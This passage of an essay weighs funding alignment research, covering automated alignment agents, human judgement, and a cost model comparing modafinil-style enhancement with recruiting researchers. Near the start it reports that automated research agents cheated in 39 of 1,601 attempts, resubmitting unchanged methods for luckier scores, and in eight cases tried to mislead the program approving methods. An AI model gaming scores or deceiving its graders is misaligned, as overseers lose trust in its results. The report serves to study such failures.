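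A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model, and the scoring program disqualified models whose general abilities had clearly declined. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each automated winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is, and they don't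 treat the result as a direct comparison.

Anthropic's summary makes the gap between automated and human research look larger than it was. Anthropic reports that, on deception, automated research closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score and human researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over all the human proposals. According to the same summary, the best automated method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human proposal at around 65 to 70%.

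Even so, automated researchers cost far less per hour. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while running the model for an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. Renting GPUs, at a guessed price of $3 an hour, would add up to $720.

Alignment research of this kind is unusually easy to automate because a benchmark already defines success, but somebody first had to notice the failure and build the benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks have no such reliable check, so automated research could produce a convincing solution with errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an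 unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight of the 39, the agents tried to mislead the program that approved methods.

Returns may diminish even faster for automated researchers than for people. Trammell notes that copies of the same model share the same biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr together. In Anthropic's experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique. But the agents kept improving, and more varied ideas weren't associated with better scores, so the lack of variety may not matter for a well-defined benchmark. It matters much more if Soares is right that alignment needs somebody to find a new direction.

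### Judgement and execution

How much a human researcher adds alongside AI systems depends on how the two kinds of work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple possibilities. Suppose people supply 600 units of research and AI systems supply 5,400. If the two add up, making every person 5% more productive raises the total by 30 units, or 0.5%, and that percentage shrinks as AI systems do more. If people mainly direct and check the AI systems' work, it is more accurate to multiply human judgement by AI labour. A 5% improvement in judgement then raises the total by 5%, or 300 units.

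*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason why a shortage of human labour could hold back research at AI companies. If AI agents lack taste in research and can help with only some parts of the process, each additional agent contributes less than the one before unless the number of people also grows.

On well-defined tasks, Anthropic's experiment counts against the multiplicative model. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Both groups had read the same literature, though, most of it presumably written by people. A critic of the multiplicative model also doubts that supervision will be the bottleneck for long, and would instead work on deploying more powerful models safely, which the critic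 expects to be the main obstacle. But somebody still has to judge whether the result is right in research that can't be scored with a benchmark.

Most of MATS's interviewees worked on technical safety, and they already see judgement becoming more valuable. Senior engineers notice and correct poor design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. Organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Most technical organisations expect people who create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years. MATS hasn't formally checked whether the predictions in its 2024 report were accurate, so these forecasts deserve some caution.

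If they're right, a junior who mainly runs experiments for other people is becoming worth less to hire, while a recruit who has an original agenda or can tell good automated research from bad is becoming worth more. The training programmes would then have to select for qualities that employers say often don't show within three months.

Senior researchers become more valuable, and so does anything that improves their judgement. But the available enhancers have mostly shown effects on things other than judgement. In the knapsack and chess experiments, stimulants made people spend longer on each problem, and the knapsack players' choices became less systematic. Stimulants may also make dull work more bearable, but an AI agent will now do much of that work for $4 an hour. At that rate, 2,000 hours a year cost $8,000, or 4% of what a nonprofit might spend on a researcher. If the researcher can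 give the agent enough useful work, the donor may get more from the agent than from a drug that helps the researcher do the same tasks for longer.

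## A calculation with explicit assumptions

Suppose a donor pays *c* dollars a year to enhance an average researcher, whose output rises by a proportion *g*. The donor gets *g* researcher-years for *c* dollars. A recruit who costs *k* dollars a year and produces *q* times as much as the average researcher gives the donor *q* researcher-years for *k* dollars. Enhancement buys more research per dollar when

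*g* ÷ *c* > *q* ÷ *k*

Multiplying both sides by *c* gives the break-even gain:

break-even gain = *q* × *c* ÷ *k*

With *c* = $1,000, *q* = 0.5 and *k* = $250,000, the break-even gain is 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ 250,000 = 0.002, or 0.2%. In a 40-hour week, that is about five minutes of extra useful work.

These inputs are illustrative. Modafinil costs about $105 a year, so a *c* of $1,000 leaves roughly $900 for medical appointments. The *q* of 0.5 is a little below the median researcher's 0.61 researcher-years in the log-normal example, to allow for some of a mentor's time. This *q* only makes sense as an average over many recruits. A commenter on Scott Alexander's *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* thought that even very sharp researchers who fit the same description could differ in impact by four orders of magnitude or more.

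### What a recruit costs

Advertised salaries for technical safety work differ by a factor of about four. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, offers $120,000 to $190,000 for a *Research Scientist*. Most salaries at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, are between $150,000 and $400,000. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, offers $286,000 to $503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, according to a job-board copy of the advertisement. OpenAI offers almost the same range for a *Researcher, Alignment*, $295,000 to $500,000, but adds equity.

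The middle of FAR.AI's salary range is $155,000. An employer also pays payroll taxes, office costs, computing and benefits, which at METR include health insurance, meals and a retirement contribution of up to 8% of salary. If all this adds 40%, which is a guess, the cost rises to $217,000 a year. The donor may also have to pay for training. The earlier estimate of $163,000 per added researcher comes to about $33,000 a year over a five-year career, which brings the total to about $250,000 a year.

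That may be too low. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time staff, or $317,000 each. Its expansion plan budgets $5.1 million for 16.02 people, so each extra person would cost about $324,000. Forethought studies AI strategy, not technical alignment, but its budget covers all the organisation's costs. Some of its staff presumably do no research, which would make the cost per researcher higher. Adding the same training cost to $317,000 gives a *k* of $350,000 and a break-even gain of 0.14%.

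The middle of METR's salary range is about $395,000, and the same allowances bring *k* to roughly $585,000. A recruit who can earn that salary probably has a higher *q* too. If they produced 1.17 researcher-years annually, they would cost $500,000 per researcher-year, the same as the illustrative recruit. A donor therefore needs to know only the ratio of *k* to *q*, not each value separately.

### From 3% to 0.5%

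Suppose half of the 600 alignment researchers agree to take modafinil and each gains the 3% from the earlier rule of thumb. These 300 users then add 9 researcher-years for $300,000, or about $33,000 each. Adding a researcher-year through recruitment costs $500,000, fifteen times as much.

But the 3% assumes that the whole gain on laboratory tests carries over to research, and the knapsack experiment gave some reason to fear a loss instead. A donor should weight each possibility by its probability. The odds below are invented:

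| Chance of +3% | Chance of no effect | Chance of −2% | Expected gain | Cost per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.5% | $200,000 |
| 24% | 50% | 26% | 0.2% | $500,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 0 | No gain at any price |

With the first set of odds, enhancement still costs less than half as much as recruitment. Moving six percentage points from benefit to harm makes their costs equal, and moving ten removes the expected gain. No one could use the existing trials to tell a 30% chance from a 24% chance, so a donor who starts near these odds can't be confident about which costs less.

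In the bad outcome, the donor pays $300,000 and the field loses 6 researcher-years. An unproductive recruit wastes a salary and some of a mentor's time, but doesn't make 300 other people less productive. If half of the harmed users noticed the harm and stopped, the average loss in the bad outcome would fall to 1%, and the expected gain in the first row would rise to 0.7%. However, a 2% loss is 48 minutes a week, which is hard to notice in work whose pace varies so much.

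### A small budget and a large one

The limit on how many people there are to enhance matters much more for a large budget. Using the first set of odds, the two budgets below buy these amounts of research in a year:

| Budget | All spent on recruits | 300 people enhanced, the rest spent on recruits | The same, if the drug gives the full 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 0.6 researcher-years | 1.5 | 9 |
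| $30 million | 60 | 60.9 | 68.4 |

Choosing enhancement multiplies the smaller donor's expected output by 2.5 and raises the larger donor's by 1.5%. Even if the drug works as well as the rule of thumb suggests, recruits supply 59 of the larger donor's 68 researcher-years.

Hiring still adds more research than the drug if returns diminish. If output grows with the square root of headcount, the 120 recruits that $30 million pays for add about 29 researcher-years instead of 60. Giving the drug to all 600 researchers would add at most 18, which would require every one of them to gain the full 3%.

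It is less certain that $30 million would find 120 new people. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the British AI Security Institute and the alignment group Timaeus announced in 2026, hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm it. So one organisation can certainly absorb a large budget. (Dividing $160 million by 80 people wouldn't give *k*, because the announcement doesn't say how many years the grant covers, and part of the money will go to computing and to other groups.)

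An organization can absorb money without adding as many researchers to the field as it hires. Resolution plans to hire experienced people and doesn't currently intend to develop those who still need substantial mentoring. It acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how fast funders can spend, and that its recruiting may worsen the shortage for others. If half of an eventual staff of 80 would otherwise have worked elsewhere in alignment, the field gains 40 people, and the cost per added researcher doubles. The 40 who would have worked elsewhere in alignment may do better work at Resolution, but a donor should count that as a productivity gain.

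Kidd has said MATS wants to launch a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. If the residency attracts experienced scientists from outside alignment, it would address the shortage more directly than another cohort of junior researchers would.

### A cross-check in QARYs

CAIS's modelled scientist, who has ten times average ability and works on a topic with a relevance of 10, produces 84 QARYs in a year. A 3% gain adds 2.5 QARYs. At $1,000 per user, that is about 2,500 QARYs per million dollars. This is well above the 170 from paying the scientist's salary, somewhat below the 3,300 from the conference workshop, and far below the 29,000 from the conference social.

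The enhancement would have to raise the scientist's output by 3.9% to match the workshop, 35% to match the social, and only 0.2% to match direct funding. The last figure equals the break-even gain above but doesn't independently confirm it, because both calculations divide $1,000 by the same number. CAIS budgets $500,000 for a year of the scientist's work, and the illustrative recruit also costs $500,000 per researcher-year.

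The figure of 2,500 QARYs per million dollars is too high for a programme with 300 users, since they can't all be ten times as able as the average machine-learning researcher. If we assume they have average ability, as CAIS did for the people at its workshop and social, a 3% gain yields about 250 QARYs per million dollars, and the expected gain of 0.5% yields about 42. The first figure is still higher than the one for funding the exceptional scientist directly, but the second is much lower.

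In the QARY model, a drug multiplies the value of the work someone already does, so it adds nothing to alignment if that work is irrelevant to it. Making the average guest at the conference social 3% more productive would add only 0.006 QARYs a year, about an eighth as much as the change of topic that CAIS assumed. Nobody has measured either effect, but if both estimates are roughly right, a donor should try to move researchers from other topics into alignment and reserve enhancement for those already working on it.

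### Changing one input at a time

The first row of the next table uses the illustrative inputs and an expected gain of 0.5%. Every other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Enhancement, cost per researcher-year | Recruitment, cost per researcher-year | Break-even gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200,000 | $500,000 | 0.2% |
| The drug certainly gives 3% | $33,000 | $500,000 | 0.2% |
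| Harm is ten points likelier and benefit ten points less likely | No gain | $500,000 | 0.2% |
| Each user costs $5,000 a year | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | 1.0% |
| Recruits are as productive as the average researcher | $200,000 | $250,000 | 0.4% |
| Recruits earn METR salaries, with *q* still 0.5 | $200,000 | $1,170,000 | 0.09% |
| Someone else pays recruits' salaries and overhead | $200,000 | $65,000 | 1.5% |
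| Half of users would have paid for the drug themselves | $400,000 | $500,000 | 0.4% |
| Ten of every eleven users would have paid | $2,200,000 | $500,000 | 2.2% |
| Returns diminish | $267,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.13% |
| AI systems replace human researchers after three years | $200,000 | $597,000 | 0.17% |
| AI systems replace human researchers after two years | $200,000 | $760,000 | 0.13% |

Four of the changes make recruitment the better choice. One is a slightly more pessimistic view of the drug. Another is raising the cost per user to $5,000, though any cost above $2,500 would be enough. Hiring a doctor and a coordinator for a combined $300,000 a year to look after 300 users would alone raise the cost per user from $1,000 to $2,000.

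Paying people who would have bought the drug anyway can also reverse the result. The ten-in-eleven case, taken from the earlier example of free supply, is probably too pessimistic here because most of the $1,000 goes on medical care that existing users may not be getting. But a donor could easily end up between that case and the starting one.

The fourth change is who pays the recruit. If graduates of a training programme join OpenAI or Anthropic, the donor pays only the $163,000 for training. If a recruit then works for five years at half the average output, each researcher-year costs the donor $65,000, a third of the cost of enhancement. The drug would need an expected gain of 1.5% to match that. The estimate leaves out any salary that the company would otherwise have spent on another safety researcher, whose place the recruit would be taking.

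Diminishing returns slightly favour enhancement. This row is based on the assumptions that recruits add half as much as they would in an uncrowded field and that a productivity gain keeps three quarters of its value. If both lost the same proportion of their value, each option would cost more but the ranking would stay the same.

The last two rows assume that a recruit needs a year of search and training before producing anything, which leaves fewer years of work over which to spread the donor's $163,000. Someone who expects automation in three years still pays only about a fifth more per researcher-year than someone who expects it in six, because most of the cost is salary, which stops when the work does. If an AI company pays the salary, the date of automation matters much more. The $65,000 rises to $163,000 with three years left and to $326,000 with two, so enhancement becomes cheaper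 at some point between those dates. With one year left, automation arrives before the recruit can start work.

Some people in the field do plan on a timescale of a few years. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive that soon and is investing heavily in automating its own research. But it thinks models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers, who acquire it through long experience and intensive mentoring. If human judgement is still needed after AI systems take over most of the other work, the value of human research would not fall to zero on a particular date.

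The same formula applies to anything a donor buys for an existing researcher. For an AI agent at $8,000 a year, the break-even gain is 0.5 × 8,000 ÷ 250,000 = 1.6%. To break even, the agent has to save its user about 38 minutes a week, which seems much easier than getting a reliable 1.6% gain from a pill.

The break-even gain is proportionally smaller for someone who produces more than the average researcher. The average member of the top tenth in the log-normal example produces 3.9 researcher-years, so a $1,000 drug only has to raise that person's output by 0.05%. A project manager might save such a person three hours a week, which is worth about $146,000 at the recruit's price. A manager who did this for two or three such people would be worth hiring even at a METR salary.

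### How large a trial would have to be

A good trial could replace the invented odds with evidence. In the usual design, one group takes the drug and another takes a placebo. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect size *d*, with the conventional 5% limit on false positives, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

people. (The 15.7 is twice the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the points on the bell curve that correspond to those two requirements.) With *d* = 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people and the trial needs 3,140, five times as many as the technical field contains.

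A crossover trial needs far fewer, because everyone takes the drug for one period and the placebo for another, and each person serves as their own comparison. If the correlation between someone's scores in the two periods is *ρ*, the whole trial needs

*n* = 15.7 × (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *d*²

people. With a correlation of 0.8, this comes to about 314, roughly half the field. With a correlation of 0.5, it comes to 785, so the tests have to give consistent results for the design to work. On the same assumption of 0.8, a crossover with 123 people, the size of the creatine trial that Paul Christiano funded, would reliably detect only an effect of 0.16 or more.

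Choosing what to measure is harder. If the trial measured research output, a 3% gain would be an effect size of only about 0.03, and even the crossover would need about 3,500 people. Another short memory test would be easy to run but would repeat what existing trials have found. A reasonable compromise would be day-long tasks that resemble research, such as finding a planted error in a paper or working out why an experiment failed, with graders who don't know who took what. By the earlier rule of thumb, an effect of 0.1 on such tasks would correspond to about a 3% gain in output, and this estimate would depend much less on far transfer.

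Crossover trials have their own weaknesses. Participants get better with practice, so investigators must randomise the order of the two periods and prepare several sets of equally hard tasks. Effects of the drug, or of stopping it, could carry over into the placebo period. Many people can also tell when they have taken a stimulant, and may try harder because they expect to do well. A trial lasting a few weeks would provide little evidence about tolerance, and almost none about the slow decline in mood that the former amphetamine user described.

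### What a trial would cost and what it is worth

Suppose each participant spends four eight-hour days on tasks, two on the drug and two on the placebo. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, those 32 hours cost $4,800. Assume also $1,000 per person for medical screening, the drug and the placebo, and $400,000 in total for staff and grading. A trial with 314 people would then cost about $2.2 million, or about $1.1 million with doctoral students at $40 an hour. The medical, staff and student pay figures are guesses, and participants who drop out would raise the total.

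Using students would also save researchers' time. If all 314 participants were alignment researchers, the test days would take about 5 researcher-years, more than half of what the drug would add in a year if it worked on 300 people. Machine learning students would probably be similar enough to alignment researchers for the result to be useful, though they might not include many people like the field's best researchers, whom the drug could affect differently.

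The trial is worth something only if its result could change what the donor does. With $300,000 a year and the starting odds, a donor without a trial would choose enhancement and expect 1.5 researcher-years. A donor who knew the truth would buy the drug if it worked, getting 9 researcher-years, and otherwise pay for recruits, getting 0.6. That donor's expected output would be 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 3.1 researcher-years. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth about 1.6 researcher-years annually, or $810,000 at the cost of a recruit's researcher-year.

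A real trial can give the wrong result. With 80% power, it would fail to detect a working drug one time in five, and it would show a significant benefit for a useless one about one time in forty. If the donor buys the drug only after a significant positive result, the expected output falls to 2.6 researcher-years, and the trial is worth 1.1 researcher-years annually. If the trial takes a year and the donor uses the result for the next four, it adds 4.4 researcher-years. Spending the same $1.1 million to $2.2 million on recruitment would add 2.2 to 4.4 researcher-years.

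If human research keeps its value for about five years, a cheap trial would be worth funding and an expensive one would roughly break even. If it keeps its value for only two years, the trial takes up one of them, and one year of use is too little to recover the cost of even the cheap trial. A trial would also be worth much less to a donor who already thinks the drug almost certainly works or almost certainly doesn't. Someone with $300,000 can't afford a trial at all, although enhancement matters most to small donors. A trial would better suit a large foundation, which could share the result with everyone in the field.

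The recruitment estimate also depends on an uncertain input, which is how much MATS raises the share of people who later work in safety. MATS could measure this much more cheaply by following applicants who narrowly missed a place, as suggested earlier. If 75% of the fellows who narrowly got in later worked in safety, compared with 50% of the applicants who narrowly missed, a study with about 58 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the shares were 75% and 65%, the study would need about 330 people in each group, which would take several years of cohorts.

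For a donor who pays only for training, even a disappointing result might not change the decision. If training costs $40,800 per fellow and each recruit works for five years at half of average output, recruitment costs less than $200,000 per researcher-year as long as at least 8 in every 100 fellows enter the field because of the programme.
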